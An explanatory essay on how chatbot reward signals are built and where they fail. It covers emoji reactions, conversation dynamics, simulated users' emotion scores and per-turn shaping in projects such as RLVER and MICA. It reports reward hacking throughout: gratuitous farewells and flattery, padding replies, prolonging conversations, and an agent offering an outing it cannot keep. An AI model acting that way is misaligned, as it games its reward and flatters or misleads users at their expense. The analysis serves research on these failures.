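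The word "bye" probably explains little of the 28% gain in hearts. If messages containing it still received twice the average number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps the warmer tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users often want warmth.

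P[Love] has two other weaknesses that matter more than the excess farewells. Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped with refusals, so the team relied on the safety scorer to compensate. To stop the farewells, they suggest counting the love score only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two, but they did not test this. OpenAI faced a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much.

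### What a missing heart means

P[Love] treats every message without a heart as a negative example, although plenty of satisfied people never react. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate the two things that have to happen before a reaction appears:

chance of a reaction = chance that the user likes the reply × chance that a user who likes it reacts

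Suppose 80% of people like a chatbot's tax advice but only 1% of those react, while 40% like its birthday poem and 10% of those react. The advice gets a reaction 0.8% of the time and the poem 4%. A scorer trained on the raw reactions would rate the poem five times as highly, even though half as many people liked it.

Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate liking and another to estimate the tendency to react, and use both to estimate how likely it is that a silent user was satisfied. They prove that the correction removes the bias if these estimates are right. This condition is hard to meet because the logs record only the product of liking and reacting. A reaction rate of 0.8% fits 80% liking and 1% reacting as well as it fits 1% liking and 80% reacting. The team tested the method on datasets with known ratings, hiding some of them to imitate users who don't react, so how well it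 works for real silent users is still unknown.

A user's next message can be more informative than an emoji. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a way to train on the feedback people write during a conversation and on their longer history with the chatbot. The method did better than strong baselines at serving individual users, though the experiments used a fixed set of past conversations and did not update a live chatbot.

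### When the scorer falls behind the policy

Another Meta team ended up relying much less on reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) developed 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained scorers to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. These signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The team kept only the scorers for thumbs-up and user replies, and used them to select training examples. The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices between two replies.

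The preference model could be over-optimised too. On prompts from real users, it rated version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, which was unusually high. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long public test, active users engaged with the characters 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign and aim for about 60%.

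Their results also show that a scorer can quickly go out of date. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of reply comparisons from the September batch but only 57.2% from the October batch. When annotators chatted with the character themselves instead of reading old conversations, agreement fell from 60.8% in September to 50.3% in October, which is about chance. Adding the October data to the training set raised the two October figures to 72.1% and 64.4%. A developer who trains a scorer once and keeps using it may therefore be rewarding new replies almost at random.

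### The shape of a conversation

Even when users neither rate nor react, their conversations show a pattern of pauses, repetitions and changes of subject. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether that pattern predicts satisfaction. It used about 2,100 conversations between crowdworkers and an AI assistant. Each participant had written down a goal for the conversation and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

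Their method, TRACE, first converts every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. A conversation then becomes a path through that space, which TRACE describes with measures such as:

- how similar the assistant's replies are to one another
- how far each reply is from the message it answers, and whether that distance is growing
- how far the conversation drifts from the user's goal
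- how long the pauses are, and how regular

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turns these measures into a predicted rating. In the earlier kettle exchange, the agent's two apologies would lie close together. TRACE would therefore detect the repetition without using the words themselves, but it could not detect the failed refund.

Gooding and Grefenstette compared TRACE with a language model that read the whole transcript and scored it from 1 to 5. Each method had to pick the higher-rated conversation in each of 5,423 pairs from 76 participants. The trained models were always tested on a participant left out of their training data.

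| What the scorer used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Shape of the conversation | 68.2% |
| Text of the conversation | 70.0% |
| Both | 80.2% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The difference between shape and text is too small to be statistically reliable, but combining them scored ten percentage points higher than text alone. Shape did better for brainstorming (74.4% against 67.5%), and text did better for accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%), where people tend to say directly whether they are satisfied.

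Some of those ten points may have little to do with shape. The random forest was trained on other participants' ratings in the same dataset, whereas the language model had only a prompt, so the combined scorer may have been better adapted to these raters. The language model also gave whole numbers, which must often have produced ties that a finer score could break. A text model trained on the same ratings would have been a fairer comparison. TRACE also uses the user's written goal, which most chatbots lack because few users write one down before they start.

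Gooding and Grefenstette did not train an agent on these scores, and doing so could create new reward hacks. For example, ratings were higher when the assistant took longer to produce its replies. People may have rated those replies higher because they were fuller, but an agent could get the same reward by padding.

### What a developer can inspect

Developers can examine a learned scorer's training data, which is how Han and colleagues traced the farewells to their source. They also found that P[Love] correlated only weakly with reply length (0.10), and the trained chatbots' replies stayed about the same length. Nie and colleagues routinely compare preferred and rejected replies for emojis, formatting and stock phrases to catch habits the scorer might reward by accident.

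A developer with access to the scorer can also change one detail of a reply and see how the score changes. Adding a goodbye to a thousand ordinary answers would have exposed the weakness in P[Love] before any training. But the developer can't read the reason for a particular score from billions of weights. To find out how their chatbots had changed, Han and colleagues used a sentiment classifier and read examples, and they concede that this approach doesn't scale and misses subtler changes. They add that the problem is worse with user reactions than with annotators' ratings, because researchers write the annotators' guidelines but don't control why someone taps a heart. Some developers instead use preference data to train a model that writes rubrics, which people can at least read.

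TRACE's inputs have names, which makes it easier to examine, but a developer who trusted two of these names would draw the wrong conclusions. Gooding and Grefenstette write that conversations with more "semantic cohesion", which they define as the similarity between a user's message and the conversation so far, had higher satisfaction. But its coefficient in their main results is −3.04, which means that satisfaction was lower when cohesion was higher. "Model adherence to goal" is actually a distance from the goal, and its coefficient is positive, so the assistant's replies were further from the goal in the conversations that people preferred.

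## The simulated user's mood as the reward

A satisfaction estimator gives only a score, but a language model playing the user can also give a reason, because a developer can instruct it to write down the user's thoughts before choosing a score. Tencent researchers Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, which presented SAGE, a test that ranks chatbots by a simulated user's mood at the end of a conversation. Wang and colleagues, a Tencent team with many of the same members, then used SAGE's emotion score as the reward in RLVER. Both projects deal with the emotional support people seek from friends, such as talking over a breakup or a bad day at work.

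### Building a user

Each simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. To create the persona, a program draws some character traits, an age and three remarks that such a person might make to friends. A language model expands these into a portrait with a name, job, habits, hobbies and way of speaking. In the prompt's sample portrait, the traits "extrovert, casual, and impatient" and three remarks about exercise become Li Jiajun, a 28-year-old singing teacher. He works out every day, reads online novels because he lacks the patience for classics, and gets angry at anything that gets in the way of solving a problem. For the emotional-support test, Zhang and colleagues added traits such as anger, suspicion and anxiety.

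The background explains why the character wants to talk. The language model starts from a topic, such as how to break up with a partner, and writes what caused the trouble, a timeline with the character's thoughts at each stage, the conflicts, and the solutions that have already failed. In these experiments, every character's goal is to have a heart-to-heart talk and come away emotionally satisfied.

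The hidden intention is what the character wants from the conversation. The character may hint at it but must not reveal it, so the agent has to work it out. RLVER divides its scenarios among eight hidden intentions as follows.

| What the character wants | Training scenarios | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that they were not at fault | 66 | 11 |
| Help with reflecting on themselves | 66 | 13 |
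| A critical analysis of the problem | 66 | 12 |
| Deep empathy, not just comfort | 64 | 13 |
| Someone to listen while they vent | 63 | 12 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 | 11 |
| Advice that really helps | 58 | 15 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 | 13 |

Along with the background, the language model writes rules for the character's reactions. These rules describe how the character talks in a good, middling or bad mood, and which kinds of reply raise or lower the emotion score. Replies that fit the character's hidden intention score well. If a character wants to hear that they were not at fault, an agent that gently suggests otherwise will probably lose points, even if the background shows that the character was partly to blame.

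### From a reply to a new score

After each reply from the agent, the simulated user's language model works in two stages: it updates the emotion score and then writes the character's next message. For the update, it receives the persona, the background, the conversation so far and the current score, and it answers five questions:

1. What is the agent trying to express?
2. Does the reply fit the character's goal and hidden intention, and if not, why not?
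3. What is going through the character's mind?
4. How does the character feel about the reply?
5. By how many points, from −10 to 10, does the character's emotion change?

Zhang and colleagues present the answers about the character's mind and feelings as "inner thoughts" that explain the score. The program then adds the change to the old score, so the language model only has to decide how far the last reply moved the character's mood, rather than rate the mood from scratch on a scale of 0 to 100. A character who starts at 40 needs at least six replies to reach 100.

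The name "emotion" is slightly misleading because the score is closer to satisfaction with the conversation than to emotional state in general. The prompt defines it as a mixture of emotion and participation, which together represent whether the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. Someone who is miserable about a breakup could therefore score 90 while talking to a good listener.

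Before the character answers, the program converts the score into an instruction.

| Emotion score | Instruction for the next message |
|---|---|
| 100 | Thank the agent, say goodbye and leave |
| 70 to 99 | Respond fairly positively |
| 40 to 69 | Show neither positive nor negative feelings |
| 10 to 39 | Respond fairly negatively |
| Below 10 | Say goodbye and leave |

The language model combines this instruction with the persona, the background and its answers to the first four questions. It selects an attitude, aim, tone and content, then writes a short message. The agent never receives the score or the inner thoughts, but the character's words reflect them. A clumsy reply therefore lowers the score and makes the character less cooperative on the next turn.

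### One turn with four chatbots

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which four chatbots answer the same opening message from a character whose score is 40. The character says it has been going to a lot of events but always feels that something is missing, and asks whether the chatbot has ever felt that way.

| Chatbot | Reply | New score | Character's next message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Suggests a longing for deeper connection or meaning, and offers to work out together what is missing | 50 | Agrees that the events are lively but leave a hollow feeling |
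| o3 | Lists four possible "gaps" and several exercises for closing them | 45 | Describes a blind date who hardly reacted, and how much that hurt |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Claims to know the feeling and suggests noticing moments that make the heart race | 35 | Doubts this, because the emptiness grows once an event ends |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compares the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base and lists possible causes | 30 | Calls the analogy impressive but asks whether it understands coming home to an empty house |

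GPT-4o's reply earned the maximum of 10 points. Gemini's lost 10, which moved the character from the neutral band into the negative one, and the character's next message contains a complaint. Gemini's reply probably scored badly because a lonely person would dislike hearing about a chatbot's knowledge base. It is less clear why o3's long checklist earned 5 points while DeepSeek-R1's friendlier suggestion lost 5. The character's inner thoughts should explain the difference, but the published example includes only the messages and scores.

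If these conversations had ended there and formed a GRPO group, their rewards would have been 0.50, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30. With a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.08, GPT-4o's reply would get an advantage of +1.26, o3's +0.63, DeepSeek-R1's −0.63 and Gemini's −1.26. RLVER's groups also contain four conversations, though all from the same policy, so a judgement of five points either way can decide whether training encourages or discourages a reply.

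### From the score to the reward

RLVER's final reward is the simulated user's last emotion score divided by 100. Some agents have to write a plan between special tags before each reply. An agent that breaks this format gets a reward of zero, the same as if the user's emotion score had fallen to zero.

The rules for ending a conversation are less clear. In Wang and colleagues' description of the method, a conversation ends at a turn limit or when the score falls to about zero. In their experimental setup, it ends when the character's emotional goal is met or after ten turns, but their list of settings fixes the number of turns at eight. Anyone repeating the experiment from the paper alone would have to choose between these rules, and the choice could affect what the agent learns. Starting from 40, a patient agent that gains 6 points with every reply would finish at 88 after eight turns but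 at 100 after ten.

It is also somewhat unclear when the agent receives its reward. Just after giving the formula, Wang and colleagues write that the per-turn reward "directly uses the instantaneous emotion score" for intermediate steps of training. But when they describe the training loop and the experiments, they mention only the final score, which serves as the reward for the whole conversation. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they call the scores "reward signals", which fits either design. The reported results most likely come from a final reward, since that is what they describe in the experimental setup.

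The two designs would train the agent differently. Suppose a character starts at 40 and the scores after four replies are 50, 60, 52 and 62. A final reward gives the whole conversation 0.62, including the third reply, which lowered the score by 8 points. If each reply instead received the current score as its reward, the third would get 52 and the first only 50, even though the first raised the score by 10 points. *MICA* (2026), a later project on emotional support, avoids rewarding the current state because it mixes the quality of a reply with the effects of earlier ones. An agent rewarded with the current score on every turn could also raise its total by prolonging the conversation.

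### The training experiment

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot with 7 billion parameters and no special training in emotional support. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, played the users in the 500 training scenarios. The team trained four agents, one for each combination of algorithm (PPO or GRPO) and reply style (with or without a written plan before each reply). The agents held one conversation per scenario at a time under PPO and four under GRPO.

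Training didn't require people to rate the conversations. Each step used a batch of 32. If that means 32 scenarios, the first 350 steps of PPO took about 11,200 conversations, and each character came up about 22 times. GRPO would have needed four times as many conversations.

DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the test, which used 100 new scenarios with the same eight hidden intentions. Another test replaced emotional support with casual chat, where some characters wanted to discuss an interest and others waited for the agent to lead. The table shows the average final emotion score in each test and the share of conversations that ended at the extremes.

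| Agent | Support score | Reached 100 | Ended below 10 | Chat score | Chat ended below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 | 58% |
| PPO with planning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 | 30% |
| PPO without planning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 | 37% |
| GRPO with planning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 | 42% |
| GRPO without planning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 | 11% |
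| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 | 17% |
| o3 | 62.7 | 32% | 14% | 83.0 | 9% |

The best agent, a small model, saw its score rise from 13.3 to 79.2, about level with GPT-4o and well above o3, both leading commercial models at the time. Extra size alone would not have produced this gain, since a Qwen2.5 model ten times the size scored only 19.1 in Zhang and colleagues' ranking.

The comparison with commercial models favors the trained agent, which had already held thousands of conversations with DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user. The commercial models had only a short instruction to be emotionally intelligent. The result shows that a small model can learn from this reward what pleases DeepSeek-V3's characters, but not how much of the gain would remain if another model or a person took the user's place.

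Results from casual chat give a first indication of how well the training transfers, although DeepSeek-V3 played those users too. They suggest that most of what the agent learned is specific to comforting people. The best agent gained 24 points in chat, compared with 66 in emotional support, and 30% of its chats still ended with the character in the lowest band. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 3 points ahead of the agent in emotional support but 21 points ahead in chat.

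Wang and colleagues conclude that planning helps and that PPO can reach higher performance than GRPO but is less steady. The evidence for planning is fairly consistent, since the planning agent did better with both algorithms and in both tests. But only the prompt without planning tells the agent to write brief, casual replies with interjections and loose grammar, which may explain some of the gap. A character who wants a careful analysis of a family conflict might not appreciate such replies.

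The advantage of PPO over GRPO is weaker. For the GRPO agent with planning, the paper gives a score of 72.0 in its main results but 77.7 in a later discussion. On 30 test scenarios tracked throughout training, this agent reached 83.8, while PPO with planning reached 79.7. PPO without planning was the least stable, and its score on those scenarios collapsed during training and ended at 56.7.

### Mathematics, code and instructions

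Training on one skill can damage others, so Wang and colleagues tested the agents on math (MATH500), programming (LiveCodeBench) and instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words (IFEval).

| Agent | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO with planning | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| PPO without planning | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
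| GRPO with planning | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |
| GRPO without planning | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |

The changes are mostly small. The best support agent's drop of 1.2 points in mathematics amounts to six problems out of 500. All four agents got slightly worse at mathematics and slightly better at programming, but nothing in the training would obviously improve a model's code, so the gains may well be chance. Serious damage to general ability is unlikely given these results, but the tests do not measure whether an agent that has learned to please people also becomes less willing to correct them.

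### From solutions to praise and empathy

Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in the agents' replies at different stages of training to find out how the agents raised the score. Early on, nearly every strategy lowered the character's mood, including attempts at empathy. As training continued, the agents used praise and what the team calls deep empathy more often, and both began to raise the score. On the paper's frequency scale, deep empathy went from 0.8 to 6.53 for PPO with planning, but only to 2.1 without it.

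The label "deep empathy" includes restating the person's problem, recognising a feeling they haven't mentioned, agreeing with them by describing what the supporter would do, and telling a story from the supporter's own life. A language model has no such life. The training prompts tell the agent that it is chatting with a friend, and in one published conversation the version of the agent without planning offers to go out for a bite to eat. The reward does not penalise offers that the agent cannot keep.

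Advice tailored to the person's situation was rare from the beginning and stayed rare in all four agents, so it did not decline as the phrase "from solutions to empathy" might suggest. For PPO with planning, each use of such advice initially lost about 4 points but later produced a small gain, so the agent apparently got better at choosing when to offer it.

The evidence for a move away from solutions comes from a separate analysis, in which a language model rated each agent from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy). The untrained model scored −3.33. With planning, the final PPO agent scored +4.08 and the final GRPO agent +3.92. These scores are consistent with RLVER's strategy counts if the untrained model mostly gave general advice, such as telling people to communicate more. SAGE's longer list of strategies includes general advice, but the list used for RLVER's counts omits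 it, so those counts would not show a fall in such advice.

Wang and colleagues interpret the change as "genuine empathy" and describe advice and problem analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward discourages. This is hard to accept in full, because in 184 of their 500 training scenarios the hidden intention is to get advice or an analysis, and an agent that answers those characters well isn't taking a shortcut. Under the prompt for writing backgrounds, a character should also put the hidden intention first, "rather than seeking specific advice". The agents learned the preferences that the designers had written into the simulated users, which is how the method should work, but this provides little evidence about whether people in general prefer empathy to solutions.

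In a separate comparison, a judge model scored the agents' conversations from 1 to 5 on several skills. PPO with planning did best on insight into the person's needs (3.44) and depth of empathy (3.56), while PPO without planning did best on practical suggestions (3.77).

In two published conversations, the character has suggested an idea at work that the boss and colleagues rejected, and the hidden wish is for sincere praise and support. The agent without planning proposes turning the idea into a document and polishing it together. When the character says it would feel better to hear that someone believed in them, the agent returns to the document. The agent with planning praises the character's courage and honesty and calls their behaviour leadership. This is much closer to the hidden wish, but the agent never asks what the idea was, although the boss had said it lacked depth.

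### Why a harder user produced worse agents

According to Wang and colleagues, the ordinary simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when the agent has missed the user's hidden intention. They therefore built a harder version that reveals less about its needs and responds positively only when the agent addresses them directly. To keep the conversation informative, this version shares more detail about its life.

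The team measured the difference by giving both versions the same conversations and final replies. The ordinary user's score rose after 52.4% of these replies and the harder user's after 33.1%. A language model also rated how openly each version expressed its feelings and needs, giving the ordinary user 78.6% and the harder user 63.6%.

Training with a harder simulated user produced a worse agent, even for difficult people. All four agents below used PPO, and each took both the ordinary test and a test with the harder user.

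| User in training | Planning | Score on ordinary test | Score on harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harder | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Harder | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Agents trained on the harder user did worse than those trained on the ordinary user, even on the harder test. With planning, the gap on that test was 15 points. Without planning, the agent trained on the harder user scored 19.8 on the ordinary test, only slightly above the untrained model's 13.3.

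Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict, reserved user gives a weak agent too little to learn from. The untrained model already drove away the ordinary user in most conversations. With a stricter user, even more early conversations would end with a reward near zero. PPO's value network would soon learn to predict this, usually correctly, and the advantage would be too small to show the agent which replies were slightly better. An easier user rewards partial successes, which the agent can build on.

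The skills the agents developed fit this explanation. With planning, the agent trained on the harder user improved in empathy and insight but got worse at practical suggestions. Wang and colleagues think that most of its conversations never reached the point where suggestions would have been welcome, so it had few chances to practise making them. Without planning, the agent improved little or not at all in any of the skills they measured.

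Instability may explain part of the worst result, since PPO without planning also collapsed during training with the ordinary user. The team reports no GRPO agents trained on the harder user, which would have helped to separate the effect of instability from that of the harder user. It also compared only fixed levels of difficulty, so an agent that learned the basics with the ordinary user might still benefit from moving on to the harder one.

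The best agent's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 in the harder test, where the simulated user was less open and less impressed by general encouragement, even though DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both tests. A good share of the headline score therefore depends on how generous the designers made the user.

### The argument against learned rewards

Wang and colleagues present their reward as a way to avoid reward hacking and the opacity of learned reward models. They describe emotion scores as "interpretable proxies for simulated user satisfaction", since each change comes with written reasons. They also call the scores consistent, verifiable and deterministic, which would mean the same conversation always gets the same score.

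They add that variety protects against reward hacking better than a scorer with one set of tastes, because a trick that pleases a character who wants praise may annoy one who wants criticism. They also prefer a simulated user to a judge model with a fixed prompt, because the simulated user follows the person's mood as it changes. The method needs no expensive human ratings. As evidence that the score measures something real, they cite SAGE's reported agreement with a psychological questionnaire and with ratings of empathy.

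The written reasoning is an advantage over a scorer like P[Love]. If a character's thoughts show delight at a false promise, a developer can read them, spot the problem, and change the prompt. With P[Love], Han and colleagues had to infer the problem from the behavior of a chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

Still, the contrast with learned rewards is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest, because DeepSeek-V3 is a trained network and its output is the reward. Unlike a satisfaction estimator, it was not trained on satisfaction ratings for this purpose, and it writes out reasons. The prompt lists what to consider but doesn't specify whether a kind remark is worth 3 points or 8. That depends on the model's weights, which are as hard to interpret as any other scorer's, and the written reasons may not be what produced the number.

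The argument from variety has a similar limit, because DeepSeek-V3 plays all 500 characters. They have different jobs, troubles and wishes, but any of the model's habits can show up in all of them. The ordinary user's tendency to reward general encouragement looks like such a habit. An agent that learns to exploit it can gain points from many characters without working out what each of them wants.

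Wang and colleagues offer reply length as evidence that the agents did not hack the reward. PPO with planning at first wrote shorter replies than PPO without it, and its replies grew longer only after its scores had risen. GRPO with planning also wrote less than GRPO without it for most of training. Padding is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gains, but the team had added training terms partly to control length, and these may partly explain why the agents did not pad their replies. Length is also the easiest kind of hacking to measure. In emotional support, agents are more likely to hack the reward through flattery, which a word count cannot distinguish from sincere praise.

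## Rewarding each turn for how it changes the user's state

RLVER's simulated user updates its emotion score after every reply, but training apparently uses only the final score. Later projects on emotional support also use the intermediate scores to reward each reply for how it changed the user's state.

### Why one final score teaches slowly

Suppose an agent gives eight replies, and each one raises or lowers the emotion score by 5 points, more or less at random. A good third reply adds 5 points to the final score, but the other seven together typically move it about 13 points up or down (5 × √7), so the benefit of the third reply shows up in final scores only over many conversations. Comparing the scores after the second and third replies shows it immediately.

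A developer who has only a final reward can divide it among the replies. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) tests two simple ways to do this as baselines for its method. One divides the reward at random, which adds no information about which reply helped. The other has a judge model read the conversation and weight each reply. Those weights may be informative, but they require another model and depend on its judgment.

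If each reply gets its own reward, the developer has to decide how much later rewards should also count toward it. *UserRL* (2025) includes a scheme called reward-to-go, which gives each reply its own reward plus the discounted rewards of all later replies. A question that leads to a higher reward two turns later therefore gets some of the credit. Unlike a final score, reward-to-go doesn't count what happened before the reply.

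### Why the current mood is a poor reward

The simplest per-turn reward is the current emotion score. This credits a reply for progress that earlier replies made, as with the RLVER scores of 50, 60, 52 and 62 in the previous section.

Rewarding the agent for the user's current mood on every turn would also discourage it from satisfying anyone completely, because a SAGE character leaves once its score reaches 100. If the score starts at 40 and rises by 10 with each reply, the agent collects 50 + 60 + 70 + 80 + 90 + 100 = 450 points. An agent that raises the score to 90 at the same rate and holds it there through the tenth reply collects 800. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer episodes.

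Rewarding improvements without penalising setbacks is no better. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe how Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A support agent rewarded in this way could learn to upset and console the user over and over.

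### Distance from a satisfied user

*MICA*, a project of the company NatureSelect and three Chinese universities, makes setbacks cost as much as improvements earn. It describes the user by three unmet needs:

- cognitive: someone who understands their situation and their thinking
- affective: someone who acknowledges and soothes their feelings
- proactive: encouragement that makes them feel able to act

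Each need is a coordinate, and a user at (0, 0, 0) needs nothing more. One language model plays the user, while a separate judge model scores how far each reply moved the user along each axis. The program then calculates

distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

reward = distance before the reply − distance after it

For example, a user at (3, 4, 0) mainly needs comfort, and the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. If a reply fully meets the affective need, the user moves to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls to 3, and the reward is 2.

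Because of the square root, a reply earns more for addressing the greater need. From (3, 4, 0), taking 2 points off the affective need earns 1.39, while taking them off the cognitive need earns 0.88. The formula can also penalise too much comfort. If the user is at (3, 0, 0) and more soothing pushes the affective coordinate to −2, the distance rises to 3.61 and the reply loses 0.61. This only happens if the program lets a coordinate pass zero, and MICA doesn't specify whether it does.

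Over a conversation, the distances in the middle cancel. If the distance goes from 5 to 3, then 4, then 1, the rewards are 2, −1 and 3, and they add up to 4, which is 5 − 1. In general,

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d₍T−1₎ − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

where d₀ is the starting distance and d_T the distance after the last reply. An agent that upsets the user and then restores the earlier mood gains nothing overall.

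### What potential-based shaping guarantees

MICA's reward takes its form from potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, looked for extra rewards that guide a learner without changing which policy is best. They give every state a potential Φ, a number that can serve as a rough estimate of how good it is to be there, and add this to the ordinary reward:

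extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

When the extra rewards are discounted and summed, every potential cancels except the first and the last. If the last one is zero, only −Φ(starting state) remains. Policies can't affect the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for undiscounted episodes of limited length. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

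*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states two conditions: the γ in the extra reward must match the γ in the return, and the final potential must be zero. MICA meets neither, but it has to break the second because it has no ordinary reward to add the shaping to. If the final potential were also zero, every conversation from the same start would earn the same total, and the agent would have nothing to learn.

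Because MICA keeps the final distance, the total reward is the starting distance minus the final distance. The scenario fixes the starting distance, so the agent can only raise the total by leaving the user closer to satisfied. Without discounting, this is equivalent to a reward at the end of minus the final distance, plus proper shaping that delivers the same reward earlier.

The judge's accuracy matters more in MICA than in ordinary shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee for ordinary shaping holds however inaccurate the potential is, because the ordinary reward still defines the goal. In MICA, the judge's distance defines the goal, so if the judge mistakes flattery for comfort at the end of a conversation, the agent learns to flatter.

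The mismatch in γ has a milder effect. MICA multiplies rewards by γ = 0.95 for each turn that passes but leaves γ out of the difference in distance. Seen from the start of the conversation, a 2-point fall in distance is worth 2 on the first turn but 1.26 on the tenth, so the agent has a mild incentive to bring relief early.

### MICA's two comparisons

MICA trains without a value network, so it must compare each reward with other rewards. It runs four rollouts per scenario, calculates two advantages for each reply and averages them.

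The first advantage compares each reply's reward-to-go with that of replies at the same turn in the other rollouts. In MICA's training data, reward-to-go tended to rise with the turn number, so a comparison across all turns would have favoured later replies just because of their position. The second advantage compares each reply's immediate reward with the immediate rewards of all replies in the four rollouts. Immediate rewards showed no trend over the conversation, and the larger pool gives a steadier average.

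Suppose the agent's third reply is a painful but useful question. It increases the distance by 0.5, so its immediate reward is −0.5. If immediate rewards in the group average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the question's immediate-reward advantage is −1. But the user's answer leads to better replies later, so the question's reward-to-go is 3. If reward-to-go averages 1.5 across the four third replies, with a standard deviation of 1, the question's reward-to-go advantage is +1.5. The mean of the two advantages is +0.25, so training makes the question slightly more likely. Training on immediate rewards alone would make it less likely.

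Replies with the same turn number can come from very different situations. Suppose one user is at distance 8 before the sixth reply and finishes at 2, while another is at 3 and finishes at 1. Without discounting, the sixth reply has a reward-to-go of 6 in the first conversation and 2 in the second. The reply in the first conversation looks better partly because earlier replies left that user with more distance to close. MICA therefore reduces the influence of earlier replies but doesn't remove it.

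### What MICA gained from per-turn credit

MICA's main test is EMPA, which has 30 private scenarios of up to 45 turns each. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the users and scores the agent. The alternatives in the table include REINFORCE++, another algorithm without a value network. "Summed" means the algorithm received the same distance rewards as MICA, added up into one score per conversation.

| Starting model | Untrained | GRPO, summed | REINFORCE++, summed | REINFORCE++, per turn | MICA |
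|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The two REINFORCE++ columns give the clearest evidence for per-turn credit, because both versions learned from the same judge's scores. Giving the rewards turn by turn added 18.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 3.3 to 5.6 for the other models. MICA's comparisons added another 4.6 to 7.9 points. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the gaps exceed the variation between runs.

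The gains were much smaller outside simulated conversations. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 51.5% to 54.2% on EmoBench, a multiple-choice test of emotional understanding, and from 54.5 to 55.8 on EQ-Bench, where a judge model scores role-play and analysis.

To test the argument against rewarding the current state, the team trained Qwen3-8B on the distance itself instead of the change in distance. When they compared replies across all turns, this agent scored 18.2, while the agent trained on the change scored 38.5. When they compared only replies with the same turn number, the scores were much closer, at 31.5 and 34.0. This restriction apparently removes much of the distortion on its own, because a fifth reply is no longer compared with a first reply, which had less time to benefit from earlier progress.

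Each of MICA's two advantage estimates also worked fairly well alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8 with immediate rewards, 54.5 with reward-to-go and 58.2 with the average of the two. Immediate rewards made training less steady, with occasional very large updates. As the team gave more weight to reward-to-go, the average test conversation grew from about 27 turns to 32. *MICA* presents this as sustained support, but simulated users don't have limited time, and a real person might prefer the shorter conversation.

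Per-turn rewards can help only if the judge distinguishes good replies from mediocre ones. In a published conversation with someone who has finally learned to parallel park, the judge gave 11 of the agent's 12 replies the same score, (1, 1, 1). The other reply, which called the user's driving licence a medal earned along the way, got (1, 3, 3). Training with other judge models led to similar results, but those judges may also give most warm replies the same score.

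### Scoring progress against anchors

*EIBench*, from Nanjing University and Alibaba, scores the user's negative emotion and their relationship with the agent, each from 0 to 100. The relationship score measures how far the user trusts the agent and wants to engage. The two scores can move separately, since an apology may calm an angry partner without restoring trust.

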